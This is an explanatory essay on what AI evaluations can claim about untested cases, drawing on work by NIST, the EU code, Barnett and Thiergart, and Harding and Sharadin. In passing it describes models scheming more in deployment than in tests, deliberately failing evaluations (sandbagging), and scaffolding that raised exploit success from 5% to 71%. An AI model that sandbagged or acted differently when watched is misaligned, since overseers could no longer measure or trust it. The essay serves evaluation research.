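# Stating the space of possibilities in AI capability and safety evaluations

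## What an evaluation claims about cases it did not test

In an AI evaluation, someone gives an AI system a set of tasks, records what it does, and draws a conclusion about what it can do or how it tends to behave. Developers, government institutes and outside researchers run these tests to decide whether a system is fit for some use and whether it could do serious harm. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, sorts safety evaluations into two broad kinds. Some assess only a model's outputs, for example by grading its answers to a fixed list of biology questions. Others assess what people do with the model. An uplift study compares how well testers finish a task with and without the model, and in a red-teaming exercise, testers try to break its safeguards.

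An evaluation records the outputs and scores a system produced on particular runs, with particular inputs and settings. Burden (2024) argues in *Evaluating AI Evaluation* that the purpose of evaluation is prediction. An evaluator who calls a system fit for purpose is predicting how it will do on tasks she has not given it, much as a university uses an entrance exam to predict how a candidate will do in their studies. She might go from the record that "the model solved 41 of these 50 problems" to the claim that "the model can do undergraduate mathematics". Other such claims are "it cannot help a novice make a weapon" and "it rarely deceives its users". These are modal claims, meaning claims about what could, would or could not happen, as distinct from what did happen.

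Most modal claims about AI systems concern either capability (what a system can do) or propensity (what it tends to do when it has a choice). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes the same distinction and judges that current methods measure both unreliably.

A short claim can cover far more cases than were tested without anyone noticing. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) gives the example "Legal capability transfers to practice," which leaves open which work, whose practice and what counts as success. The paper proposes claiming instead that, on requests about termination clauses in Ontario that a written rule admits, final memos from one frozen application will have a substantive defect less than 3% of the time after a registered review procedure. This claim is still about memos that nobody has written yet, but a reader can tell which memos would count against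 it.

### The possibility space

A claim about untested cases requires a possibility space, which is the set of situations and behaviours the evaluator intends the claim to cover. This space has four parts.

The subject is the exact thing under evaluation, such as a bare model, a model with tools, or a product with filters and human review. Harding and Sharadin (2024) explain in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* that the boundary is a matter of choice even for a language model. The model's core is a function that takes a list of tokens (words or fragments of words) and returns a score for every possible next token. Taking in and producing text also requires a tokenizer and a procedure for picking tokens from the scores. Commercial developers often add content filters, hidden instructions and plug-ins. Harding and Sharadin draw the boundary around the core function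 and treat everything else as background conditions. A regulator who cares about a shipped product would presumably include more of these additions in the subject.

The input is what the subject receives: a question, a file, an instruction. The environment is everything the subject can observe or act on during a run, including tools, files, networks and people. The behaviour set is the kinds of action and outcome that the evaluation can record and score. If the log keeps only final answers, file deletions during the run are outside the behaviour set, and the test supports no claim about them.

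Let *S* be the subjects under consideration, *X* the inputs, *E* the environments and *B* the behaviour set. A situation is a triple *w* = (*s*, *x*, *e*). The evaluator leaves out any triples that make no sense or are of no interest, and the rest form the set *W* of admitted situations. The possibility space is *W* × *B*, which pairs every admitted situation with every behaviour that the evaluation could record in it. For a behaviour of interest, such as "produces a working exploit", *r*(*w*) is the probability that the subject shows it in situation *w*. We use a probability because language models usually sample their outputs, so the same situation can turn out differently on two runs.

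Burden's notation is close to this. He defines a task whose parameters generate its instances (such as mazes of different sizes and layouts), a separate distribution over those instances, and a system's expected response on each one. The separation is worth copying because which mazes exist is a different question from how often each one turns up.

A possibility space with ten features, each with two settings, contains 1,024 situations, and one with twenty such features contains more than a million. Burden points out that the number of samples needed for a fixed level of coverage grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, a problem that machine learning researchers know well from training and also face in evaluation.

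An evaluator's perception also limits how finely it can describe the space. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) models an evaluator by how it perceives inputs, grouping two together when the evaluator cannot tell them apart. If the system under test can tell them apart, it may behave differently on each even though the evaluator lists them as a single situation, and harder test items do not solve this problem.

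### Three forms of claim

Given a space, the claims that evaluators make about it come in three logical forms.

- An existence claim: some situation in the space produces the behaviour. In symbols, *r*(*w*) > 0 for at least one *w* in *W*. In practice evaluators want a higher bar than zero, because a model that samples at random gives almost any output some minute chance.
- A rate claim: the behaviour occurs with probability *p* under stated weights. Each situation gets a weight *q*(*w*), the weights add up to 1, and *p* is the sum of *q*(*w*) × *r*(*w*) over all of *W*.
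- An absence claim: no situation in the space produces the behaviour, so *r*(*w*) = 0 for every *w* in *W*.

The absence claim is the negation of the existence claim. Claims with "always" are absence claims too, because "the model always refuses" means "there is no situation in which the model fails to refuse".

Burden uses a hypothetical about Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, to show that one form of claim can be true while another is false. Suppose the machine could defeat a world champion but could also lose to an amateur. Then "it can beat a world champion" is true, "it always beats weaker players" is false, and its overall winning rate depends on its opponents. Someone who says the machine "is good at chess" could be referring to any of these.

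The forms of claim also need very different evidence. A single successful run establishes an existence claim if the scoring is right. A rate claim needs runs that represent the weights, plus a statistical margin. An absence claim needs either a test of every situation or an argument that covers the untested ones. *What Lies Beyond Perception* calls it a commonplace that tests bound capability only from below, and quotes Barnett and Thiergart (2024) on evaluators' "inability to establish upper bounds on capabilities". This is a fair description of open-ended spaces, but not of every space. If there are four situations and the subject behaves the same way each time, four runs settle the absence claim as firmly as the existence claim. Evaluators cannot establish an upper bound by testing alone when the space is larger than the test, or when nobody has said how large it is.

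*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) sorts safety claims in a similar way and examines how far each still holds when the system moves from test to deployment. An existence claim remains true of the condition that the evaluators observed, but by itself it is no evidence of how often the behaviour will occur in use. Claims about rates are less likely to carry over. In the worked case, a model schemes (covertly pursues aims that its operators do not share) in 5% of test runs, and the safety claim is that it will do so in at most 10% of cases once deployed. If the model behaves better when a situation looks like a test, the true deployment rate could exceed 10% even if the test results were recorded correctly.

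### "Can" is relative to facts held fixed

People seldom state a possibility space when they use the word "can", more because of how the word works than because they are careless. The philosopher David Lewis argued in *The Paradoxes of Time Travel* (1976) that saying something can happen means that it is compossible (jointly possible) with certain facts. Context determines which facts, but sometimes not well enough.

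Lewis uses the example of speaking Finnish. An ape can't do it because of its larynx and nervous system. Lewis's own larynx and nervous system don't prevent him, so relative to those facts he can speak Finnish. But he never learnt the language and would be useless as an interpreter in Helsinki, so it is also true, relative to a larger set of facts, that he can't. Lewis adds that switching to "is able to" or "has the capacity to" doesn't help, because these phrases don't come with a fixed set of facts either. He advises choosing one set and keeping to it throughout an argument.

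The linguist Angelika Kratzer's *What ‘must’ and ‘can’ must and can mean* (1977) turned this kind of relativity into a general account of such words, defining "must" through logical consequence and "can" through compatibility. Menéndez-Benito's course notes, *Quick Introduction to the Semantics of Modals* (2007), explain how this works. A phrase such as "in view of what the law provides" supplies a set of facts or rules. "Must" means that the sentence is true in every possible world (complete way that things might be) where that whole set holds, and "can" means that it is true in at least one of those worlds. In an evaluation, the admitted situations *W* take the place of those worlds. Holding fixed that tools are off removes every situation in which they are on.

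Her notes also include an example of Kratzer's that evaluators could use. Someone buys land in a distant country whose soil and climate suit hydrangeas. "Hydrangeas can grow here" is true, but "There might be hydrangeas growing here" is false if the country has never had contact with the continents that hydrangeas come from. The "can" sentence depends on circumstances, and the "might" sentence on the available evidence. Likewise, "the model can write this exploit" is about the model and its circumstances, whereas "the model might be able to write it" is about what the tests have not ruled out. After a string of failed attempts, the "might" sentence can still be true even if the "can" sentence is false. An evaluator who treats the two as equivalent will raise alarms or give assurances that the evidence does not support.

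Garrett (2026), in *Concluding Notes on “The Paradoxes of Time Travel”*, takes "compossible" in Lewis's account to mean logically compatible, and finds that the account then gives the wrong answers. There is no contradiction in a person speaking Finnish without ever having learnt it, so a lack of training would not make it true that the person can't speak Finnish. This matters for evaluations because it shows that logical consistency is far too weak a test of what a system can do. Garrett also reports a complaint by the philosopher James Van Cleve that, on Lewis's theory, no fact settles whether a man menaced by a crocodile can escape, all things considered. That complaint matters less for an evaluation, where a decision about a particular release, with particular tools and users, determines which facts to hold fixed.

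A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10⁵⁰ logically possible ten-token replies. These include the right answer to almost any short question, so we learn nothing about a model from the fact that a reply is logically possible. A narrower space covers what is technically reachable, meaning what the model could produce given its actual parameters, tools, permissions and computing budget. A still narrower one covers what is expected in use, meaning the situations that the system's users are likely to bring about. An odd string of characters that switches off a model's refusals may be reachable even though no ordinary customer would type it. That string matters a great deal to a claim about misuse, because attackers look for such strings, but hardly at all to a claim about average service quality.

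### Four situations

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model can repair a faulty program. She has two prompts, one short and one detailed, and two environments, one with tools off, where the model can only write text, and one with tools on, where it can also run the program and see the errors. She is evaluating the model alone. For simplicity, assume the model does the same thing every time it gets the same prompt in the same environment.

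| | Tools off | Tools on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Short prompt | fails | fails |
| Detailed prompt | fails | succeeds |

In four runs, one for each situation in the space, the model repaired the program once. From these runs we can conclude that the model can repair the program, that it does not always do so, and that its success rate is 25% if the situations are weighted equally.

The 25% depends on the weight given to each case as much as on the results of the runs. If nine users in ten have tools on, and half of users write the detailed prompt with tools on or off, the rate is 45%. If only one user in ten has tools on, the rate is 5%.

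If the evaluator removes the tools-on column, perhaps because her laboratory doesn't allow programs to run, two situations remain, and the model fails in both. "The model can repair the program" is now false, although the model itself has not changed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) gives an everyday example in which Jane can ride her bike given the stable facts about her own constitution, but can't given that someone has stolen it. The entry also records a worry that an agent's abilities surely do not depend on the interests of whoever is talking about them. In the program-repair example they needn't, because what the model does in each of the four situations is fixed, and the evaluator's choice only determines which of those situations her sentence is about.

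*What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, an August 2026 audit, found that access to search affects models' outputs and that accuracy scores alone don't capture significant differences in how models perform.

Whether a claim still holds when the space changes depends on which of the three forms it takes. An existence claim that holds in one space also holds in any larger space that contains it, because the successful situation is still there. An absence claim that holds in one space also holds in any part of it, but may not hold in a larger space. A rate may not hold in either a larger or a smaller space, because a new set of situations needs new weights. So if an evaluator tests only with tools off and reports that the model cannot repair the program, that absence claim is sound for the two situations tested, but it does not cover a customer who connects the model to something that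 runs code.

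## When the space of possibilities has to be stated

Whether an evaluator has to state the space of possibilities depends on what she claims. If she reports that a system did something, she only has to describe that run. If she reports how often it does something, she has to state the population of situations and how they are weighted. If she says that it cannot or never will do something, she has to state the full set of situations her claim covers, including where the set ends, because a single situation inside it could prove her wrong.

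### What a success, a rate and an absence each require

One recorded success proves that a behaviour is possible, so an evaluator who claims only that an agent completed a task doesn't need to state the space of possibilities. She still has to record the subject, the input and the environment so that others can check the run, and claim no more than the run showed. A claim that people can rely on the agent for the task requires a stated space, because it is a claim about a rate. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which draws on over 500 benchmark runs with 14 models, reports that the same agent frequently gets different results on the same task under identical conditions.

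A rate has to be stated with the population it applies to. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published NIST AI 800-3, a statistical framework for benchmark results. NIST's announcement, *New Report*, separates two quantities that evaluators often report under one name. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the questions in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy is performance across the broader universe of similar questions.

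Suppose a model always answers the same 80 of a benchmark's 100 questions correctly. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 80%, however many times the test is run. If we treat the 100 questions as a random sample from a larger population of questions, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04, so a 95% confidence interval for the model's accuracy on that population, its generalized accuracy, runs from about 72% to 88%. A second model that always gets 84 right is better on this benchmark but may not be better on the population. NIST notes that some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

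The interval in this example is valid only if the questions are a random sample from the population. A list of 100 questions doesn't determine which other questions count as similar, so the evaluator has to state which ones do.

The weights matter more when *r*(*w*), the probability of the behaviour in situation *w*, varies more from one situation to another. If *r*(*w*) is the same everywhere, any set of weights gives the same rate. In NIST's data, a set of models averaged roughly 83% on two tasks, one with word problems about simple tables and the other with logical arguments to judge valid or invalid. The models were more consistent on each individual table question than on each argument, but their performance varied more between table questions than between arguments. A customer whose work involves only a few kinds of table could therefore see a success rate far from 83%, and would need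 to know which tables the evaluators had used.

An evaluator who claims that a model never does something has to state the full space of possibilities. Suppose she tries a thousand prompts and the model refuses every time. If she drew the prompts at random from a stated population, she has good evidence that the model rarely complies with prompts from that population. She can't say that it never complies until she has said which prompts count and accounted for the ones she didn't try.

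### The assumptions behind a finding of no danger

Developers who release a model because tests found no dangerous capability are relying on an absence claim. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute set out the assumptions behind such claims in *Declare and Justify*, and argue that regulators should make developers publish and defend them.

In the usual procedure, as the paper describes it, evaluators list the ways the system could cause harm ("threat vectors"). They design proxy tasks to estimate whether the system could do the dangerous tasks, then try to get the model to do the proxy tasks. If it succeeds, the developer takes some action, such as holding back the release. If it fails, the developer infers that the model is unlikely to have dangerous capabilities.

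Inferring safety from failure requires three assumptions: that the evaluators elicited the model's full ability (elicitation), that a model that fails the proxy task cannot do the dangerous one (proxy validity), and that the list of threats is complete (threat coverage).

Suppose evaluators want to know whether a model could break into company networks, and as a proxy they give it practice servers with known flaws. The model fails. If elicitation was adequate, they can conclude that the model cannot break into the practice servers. If the proxy is also valid, they can conclude that it cannot break into a real network. But the proxy is not valid if the model could get in by talking an employee into handing over a password, because that doesn't require the skill the practice servers test. To conclude that the model cannot do serious harm of any kind, the evaluators would have to test for every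 kind of harm, not only break-ins.

Each assumption supports one step of the argument, so if one fails and the earlier steps hold, we can say what remains of the argument.

| Assumption that fails | What the evaluators can still conclude |
| --- | --- |
| Elicitation | The model did not do the proxy tasks in these runs |
| Proxy validity | The model cannot do the proxy tasks |
| Threat coverage | The model cannot cause harm in the ways on the list |

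All three are modal assumptions, since they concern prompts nobody tried, routes to the goal that the proxy doesn't test, and harms that nobody listed. Barnett and Thiergart add four assumptions for claims about models that do not exist yet. Such claims extend the set of subjects to systems that nobody can test. A developer who says "we will see warning signs before the next model becomes dangerous" assumes that certain lesser capabilities must come before the dangerous ones, and that the gap between them is wide enough for an evaluation to take place within it. The developer also assumes that someone is tracking everything that makes models more capable, and that forecasts based on those factors are accurate.

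How far a developer can justify the three basic assumptions depends on who might cause the harm. For misuse by people, evaluators have to find whatever the attackers could find, and they can gain an advantage by testing versions of the model without safety training or by fine-tuning it (training it further) for the dangerous task. If the worry is a model that acts on its own against its developers' wishes, there is no human attacker to outdo, so evaluators would have to get close to the limit of what the model can do. *Declare and Justify* concludes that it is unclear how anyone could show that they had done this.

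Barnett and Thiergart conclude that developers should declare and justify their assumptions. This follows fairly directly from the structure of the argument, because a reader who doesn't know the assumptions can't tell which row of the table applies. They also conclude that regulation based on evaluations should halt development when the justification is inadequate. This requires a further premise, that the developer bears the burden of proof, presumably because a mistaken release could do far more damage than a mistaken delay. Since they also hold that many of the assumptions cannot currently be well justified, their rule would probably stop some high-risk development immediately. Someone who thinks that would sacrifice too much can reject the halt and still accept the duty to declare.

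### Lower bounds and upper bounds

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) extend this argument in a follow-up paper, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. They argue that evaluations can establish lower bounds on capability but not upper bounds. A single observed success is enough for a lower bound, because it shows that the system can do at least that much. They reject upper bounds mainly on the premise that there is no principled way to tell whether evaluators have elicited the best a model can do.

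Their main example comes from cybersecurity. On CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark that tests whether models can find and exploit software flaws, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the buffer overflow vulnerabilities (flaws that let a program write past the memory set aside for it). Project Naptime then ran the same model with new scaffolding (software around the model that gives it tools and organises its work). The model then exploited 71% of them on a single attempt and 100% with several.

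The 5% result was correct for the original set-up, but it would have been a mistake to read it as a limit on the model under any set-up. An evaluator who had written "with this harness and these tools" would have had nothing to retract when Naptime appeared, although her readers would have learnt less about what an attacker could do.

Barnett and Thiergart allow for upper bounds relative to a declared space. They say evaluators could in principle assess the misuse risk of an existing model, provided that the evaluators are better than the attackers at finding and exploiting threats. That is an absence claim with limits: no attacker with at most a stated level of skill and access can use the model to do the harm. One limit is that the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) stay secret, because someone who steals them can fine-tune the model just as the evaluators did.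 Another is the attacker's skill, since evaluators can probably outperform amateurs but may not match a state, whose abilities are classified. Barnett and Thiergart think it extremely likely that the evaluations of their day missed important threats or drew out too little of what models could do.

They see no comparable limits for a model acting on its own. It might use abilities that no human evaluator discovered, or deliberately do badly on the test. Fine-tuning might counter this underperformance where people can supply examples of the task done well, such as known software flaws, but nobody has examples of a type of flaw that humans haven't discovered.

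These claims are about the methods of 2024, and better methods could overturn them. The general difficulty remained two years later. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans might lose control of AI systems, calls it "very difficult" to ensure that results are informative outside the settings tested.

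### Four objections

The most common complaint about stating the space of possibilities is that general-purpose systems have too many uses to list. One model might draft contracts, tutor children and operate laboratory equipment, and its developer will never hear about most of its uses. Including more of the real setting in a test also makes the results harder to interpret. Anka Reuel, who works on AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that going "from model to system to multi-agent" introduces many more sources of variance, and called the result "a mess".

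An evaluator has to state only the space her claim covers, so if she can't describe every use, she can make a claim about fewer of them. She also doesn't have to list situations one by one, since a short list of features can define a very large space. For safety claims, she can organise the space by harm instead of by use, as the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI does. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists the code's four named categories as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; offensive cyber capabilities; and harmful manipulation.

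This reply only partly succeeds. A developer who releases a general-purpose model makes one decision about all of its uses, and narrow claims don't add up to a claim about all of them. NIST's outline for a proposed standard on AI testing acknowledges that some characteristics "may be testable in theory but infeasible to address in practice". In such cases the evaluator can state the limits of her claim, but whoever decides on the release has to judge whatever falls outside them without a test result.

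A published space might also tell developers what to train for. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Max Fenkell, head of policy at the data company Scale AI, says that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, learning the test rather than the skill. Scale therefore held back the data for DualChem, its set of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and harmful applications. NIST runs a programme on the same principle, described in MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*. Outside experts supply datasets, NIST tests models on them in a closed environment, and nobody may use the data for training.

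Both projects show that an evaluator can describe the kind of question she will ask without releasing the questions. This works well only if the space is large. If it has just four situations, as in the program-repair example, anyone who reads the description knows the whole test.

Even when the space is large, a developer can use its description to write practice questions. If the model then improves across the whole space, its higher score is accurate. But the score can mislead people who use it to predict how the model will behave outside the space, even if the test questions were held back. For example, a model trained to refuse every declared kind of dangerous request may still comply with a kind that the declaration left out, and its good score would make people less likely to suspect this.

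A third worry is that a developer can declare a conveniently narrow space, for example by testing a model without tools but selling it with them. The resulting claim would be true but of little use to customers. Barnett and Thiergart propose that developers publish their assumptions, except for anything that would alert attackers to new threats, and that outside experts review them. A written exclusion such as "tools off" gives reviewers something specific to challenge. If the developer announced only that the model was safe, reviewers would first have to discover the restriction.

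A declaration makes narrowness visible, but somebody with the power to refuse the claim still has to read it, so how much the review achieves depends on the reviewer's position. NPR reports that external evaluators face an unequal power dynamic with the companies they assess, as well as possible conflicts of interest. The EU code requires independent external evaluations, but according to the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* entry on Kris Yotam's wiki, a provider is exempt if it can't appoint a qualified evaluator or if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. Similar safety depends partly on comparable benchmark performance, so a provider could avoid outside scrutiny by inferring from tested to untested cases, even though that kind of inference needs scrutiny.

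The fourth objection, from professional red-teamers, is that skilled testers with no fixed plan follow up whatever looks odd and may find failures that no list would have included. This is plausible, and planned testing is not enough by itself. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which announced the agency's draft guidance in January 2026, says that automated benchmarks "cannot meet all AI evaluation objectives". Whether testing without a plan finds more failures for the same money is an empirical question. A fair comparison would give teams with and without a plan the same model, budget and access.

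Open exploration doesn't conflict with the rule, because it produces existence claims. A tester who finds a way around a safeguard has proved that one exists and doesn't need to declare a space of possibilities first. If she finds nothing, she can report that her team looked for two weeks and found no way around the safeguards, but to claim that there is no way around them, she would have to say what the search covered. The objection does hold for budgets, since time spent working through a declared space can't be spent exploring. A team that mainly wants to find and fix flaws, and doesn't intend to claim that none remain, may be right to spend nearly all of its time on exploration.

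### What the EU code and NIST's guidance ask for

An evaluator who makes an absence claim without stating its limits has not supported it, whatever the jurisdiction, but she may not have broken any law. Legal duties depend on the jurisdiction and the kind of model. They can include steps that are not needed to support the claim, such as sending documents to a regulator, and omit steps that are needed.

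In the European Union, Article 55 of the AI Act places obligations on providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, which the European Commission describes as a small number of the most advanced models. The code of practice is a voluntary tool for meeting these obligations, as CSET explains, so a company that declines to sign it is still subject to the Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the Commission's enforcement starts on 2 August 2026 and can include requests for information and model recalls. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

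The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) applies to providers of models and not to AI systems, though it also sets out a principle of assessing risk in context. Signatories accept that they will often have to adopt at least state-of-the-art safety measures, "unless systemic risk can be conclusively ruled out" by a less advanced method. Ruling out a risk conclusively means making an absence claim, which demands more of the evaluator than any other form of claim. By the rule above, a provider who uses this exception should say for which tools, users and attackers it has ruled out the risk.

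Signatories must also develop risk scenarios for how each systemic risk could arise in real settings, ALLAI reports. Before release, they must compare each risk with tiers set in advance and work out a safety margin. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin explains that this margin must account for gaps or limitations in the model evaluations and for the chance that someone gets around the safeguards.

These requirements come close to requiring a declared space of possibilities, but they do not require one. A scenario describes one way harm could occur, and a provider can write and test ten scenarios without saying what lies between them or how many others it considered. Unless someone has written down what the evaluations were supposed to cover, nobody knows how large the gaps in them are, so the margin allowed for those gaps is little more than a guess.

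NIST's January 2026 draft guidance on benchmark evaluation, NIST AI 800-2, is voluntary. It covers defining objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting results. It recommends that evaluators define clear objectives before they select a benchmark. It notes that high-stakes risk assessments may focus on the best or worst case instead of the average, and it lists measuring worst-case behaviour as an emerging practice. For reporting, it recommends that evaluators share details of the evaluation, consider publishing results for individual questions as well as totals, and qualify their claims. Princeton University's comment on the draft discusses it practice by practice.

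The draft distinguishes two sources of statistical variation: a model's answers vary from run to run, and its score depends on which questions were sampled. It warns that the analysis may not account for other factors, such as prompt format or conditions in the task environment. An evaluator could follow this advice by telling readers that such factors exist, yet not state which prompt formats and environments her claim is meant to cover, which is the information readers of an absence claim need most.

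The Princeton researchers want evaluators to vary these factors deliberately by rewording instructions, reordering data fields and simulating failures in the services agents use. They found that agents often coped with real infrastructure failures but had trouble with trivial changes of wording. They also want claims to distinguish systems that assist a person from systems that work alone, since 90% accuracy may be good enough for an assistant but not for a system working alone. Both proposals would bring the draft closer to asking evaluators to declare a space of possibilities. NIST AI 800-3 goes part of the way by arguing that evaluators should analyse their results with an explicit statistical model and disclose its assumptions.

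International guidance is narrower. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced the first best-practice document from NAAIMES, a network of institutes in nine countries and the European Union. NAAIMES (2026) excludes red-teaming, evaluations of agents and the interpretation of results from the document's scope, though it says that many of the practices apply to agents too. Inferring what a model can or cannot do from its score is a matter of interpretation, so an evaluator could follow the document fully and get no guidance on that step.

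NIST has since turned to evaluations that involve people, and in November 2026 it invited comments on a first draft of *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* ("SI" means super intelligence). Each situation in an uplift study includes a person as well as a model, so an evaluator who reports how much a model helps novices has to say who counts as a novice, how long they had and what else they could consult.

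## Choosing what "can", "cannot" and "tends to" mean

Suppose a language model solves 30% of a set of programming problems when an evaluator simply asks it to, and 85% after she fine-tunes it on similar problems. Whether the original model can solve problems of this kind depends on the possibility space. The answer is probably yes if the space includes situations that involve fine-tuning, and probably no otherwise. The evaluator needs an account of what a capability is to decide which situations belong, because the scores don't determine that. The available accounts lead to different spaces.

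### Succeeding when the model "tries"

Harding and Sharadin think that people in machine learning already rely on an account of capability, usually without spelling it out. On this account, a model can do X if it reliably does X under at least one set of background conditions (a prompt, a procedure for picking tokens and so on). This is close to Lewis's and Kratzer's treatment of "can", with "reliably" added. Requiring reliability means that a program that picks every token at random doesn't count as able to do a sum just because it occasionally gets it right.

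Even reliable success can be a coincidence. Harding and Sharadin imagine Kevin, who has an excellent record of telling Ming vases from forgeries. He may have memorised these particular vases and their labels, or he may be picking out the battered vases, which happen to be the forgeries. Language models have succeeded on tests in both ways. BERT, an early model, scored well on tests of logical inference largely by using shortcuts, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. Its scores fell when researchers wrote examples on which the shortcuts failed. Other researchers found that GPT-4 had largely memorised a dataset they were using to test its causal reasoning.

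To exclude such cases, Harding and Sharadin add a condition about trying. A model can do X if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds at X when it tries, across questions that call for X. "Tries" is their shorthand for cases where being directed at X is the best explanation of the model's output, and it doesn't imply that the model has intentions.

They test for "trying" by changing the input and watching the output. An output counts as directed at X if it changes when the evaluator changes something relevant to X and stays the same when she changes something irrelevant. Suppose a model answers 57 when asked for 23 + 34. If it is adding, replacing 23 with 24 should change the answer, but rewording the question as "the sum of 23 and 34" should not. If the prompt begins with an instruction to always answer 57, the answer is still correct, but it will stay at 57 when 23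 becomes 24, so it is no evidence that the model can add.

In the full procedure, the evaluator starts with many questions and a success condition for each, and runs every question under several sets of background conditions. She must choose a test in advance for whether the model is trying, and she discards the outputs that fail it. The model can do X if and only if it reliably succeeds on the remaining questions under at least one set of conditions.

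A model's success rate on the questions it attempts can be very different from its score on an ordinary benchmark. If a model refuses 60 of 100 questions and gets 36 of the other 40 right, its benchmark score is 36%, but its success rate among attempts is 90%. Harding and Sharadin advise caution when a model attempts only a narrow range of questions, and the 40 in this example could well be the easy ones.

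The distinction also helps explain the effect of training models on people's preferences between answers. Developers often do this, and it makes models much less likely to try to carry out harmful requests. Harding and Sharadin argue that it mostly changes how often a model tries, and has little effect on whether it succeeds when it tries. A propensity claim about such a model should therefore include how often it tries.

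The evaluator's claim determines what she holds fixed. For a claim about the model in general, she fixes only its core function. For a claim about a deployed product, she fixes whatever the developer controls and varies what users control, which on a chatbot website is usually just the prompt. She varies the wording only in ways that could occur in practice. So a product with a perfect content filter can't produce harmful text, although the model inside it still can. When she compares two models in general, she should give each the prompt that suits it best, because the same prompt may limit one more than the other.

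The account is weakest on "cannot". The procedure has the evaluator try several sets of background conditions, but a verdict of "cannot" requires that no possible combination of prompt, sampling setting and scaffold would work.

A model that fails deliberately can also pass the behavioural test for trying. Suppose a model always adds correctly and then reports the answer plus one. Its output changes when the numbers change and stays the same when the wording changes, so it passes the test for trying to add, even though every answer is wrong. Harding and Sharadin's definition gives the right result here, because "adding and then adding one" explains the outputs better than "adding" does, but an evaluator who ran only the test would not detect the deliberate error. They accept that behavioural evidence can't fully settle what an output is directed at, and suggest that evaluators may also have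 to examine the model's internal workings.

They discuss another hard case themselves. Suppose training worked so well that no prompt could ever get a model to attempt hate speech. It might still be true that the model would produce hate speech if it tried, yet most people would say it had lost the ability. Borrowing from work on human abilities, they suggest asking whether anything the model is at all likely to do would lead to the result.

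### Capabilities and propensities as dispositions

A wine glass is fragile because it would probably break if someone struck it hard enough, whether or not anyone ever does. Philosophers call a stable property of this kind a disposition. *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann et al., 2026) argues that capabilities and propensities are also dispositions, and that evaluators should measure them the way engineers measure fragility. An engineer measures how the chance of breaking rises with the force of the blow, rather than the percentage of glasses that survive various accidents.

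They write the quantity to measure as *p*(*v* | π, θ), where *v* is the behaviour of interest, π represents the properties of the context that affect it, and θ represents the properties of the system. The evaluator holds the system fixed, varies π and estimates how the probability of *v* changes. She doesn't need to know how the system works internally, just as one can find the force that breaks a glass without knowing chemistry.

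This is the same probability as *r*(*w*), the chance of the behaviour in situation *w*, except that a few measured properties now represent the whole situation, which makes the space far easier to write down. For arithmetic, an evaluator might describe each problem by its number of steps (1 to 10), the length of its numbers (1 to 8 digits) and how difficult the carrying is (three grades). Millions of problems then fall into 10 × 8 × 3 = 240 cells, and the ends of each scale are the limits of the space. Describing problems this way assumes that those in the same cell are alike in every way that affects the result.

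Voudouris and colleagues use π to separate capabilities from propensities. Some properties of a context are demands, which make a behaviour harder or easier to carry out. Others are incentives, which make the system more or less inclined to do it. If an evaluator asks a model to attack a computer system, the number of flaws it has to exploit in sequence is a demand. Whether the user offers a moral justification, and whether there are signs that somebody is monitoring the model, are incentives. A capability is a disposition that varies with demands, and a propensity is one that varies with incentives. They consider the two conceptually independent, though a single prompt change could easily alter both. For example, telling a model that it is an expert security tester might make it more willing to help and also better at it.

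Measuring a disposition takes four steps, which Voudouris and colleagues illustrate with arithmetic:

1. Define the subject. A bare model and the same model with a calculator are different systems with different dispositions.
2. Hypothesise which properties of the context cause success or failure. For arithmetic they propose the number of steps, the length of the numbers and the complexity of the carrying.
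3. Put those properties on a scale before running the system. If the evaluator calls a problem hard because the system failed it, she can't then use its hardness to explain the failure.
4. Vary the properties systematically, repeat the runs to allow for randomness, and estimate the probability of a correct answer across the whole range.

The result would be a curve or surface instead of a single score. It might show that accuracy falls gradually as numbers get longer but drops sharply once a problem needs more than a certain number of steps. A single figure taken from it, such as the highest number of steps the system can handle with high probability, would at least be in units a reader can understand.

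Their other illustration is about honesty under pressure. The evaluator varies how much the user justifies a request, how urgent or vulnerable the user seems, and whether there are signs of oversight. She records how often the system gives procedural advice it is not supposed to give. Both illustrations are toy designs, and Voudouris and colleagues report no results for either.

The honesty design also has a flaw that shows why an evaluator should write down her behaviour set. It would measure compliance under pressure rather than honesty, because a model can give forbidden advice honestly, or refuse and lie about the reason. To measure honesty, she would have to record whether the system's statements were true.

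### What averages and difficulty scores leave out

Voudouris and colleagues mainly criticize the benchmark average. If a model scores 62.5% on MATH, a benchmark of 12,500 competition problems, that score at best estimates its accuracy on similar problems. They compare using such a score to measuring the temperature of a cup of tea with eight odd indicators, including a piece of chocolate and somebody's hand. If five of the eight react, the tea has a temperature of "62.5%". That number tends to be higher for hotter tea, but it also depends on which indicators were available.

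Suppose two models are tested on equal numbers of problems at each of four difficulty levels. The first solves every problem at the two easier levels and none at the two harder ones. The second solves half the problems at every level. Both score 50%, but a customer with only easy problems should choose the first model, and one with only hard problems should choose the second.

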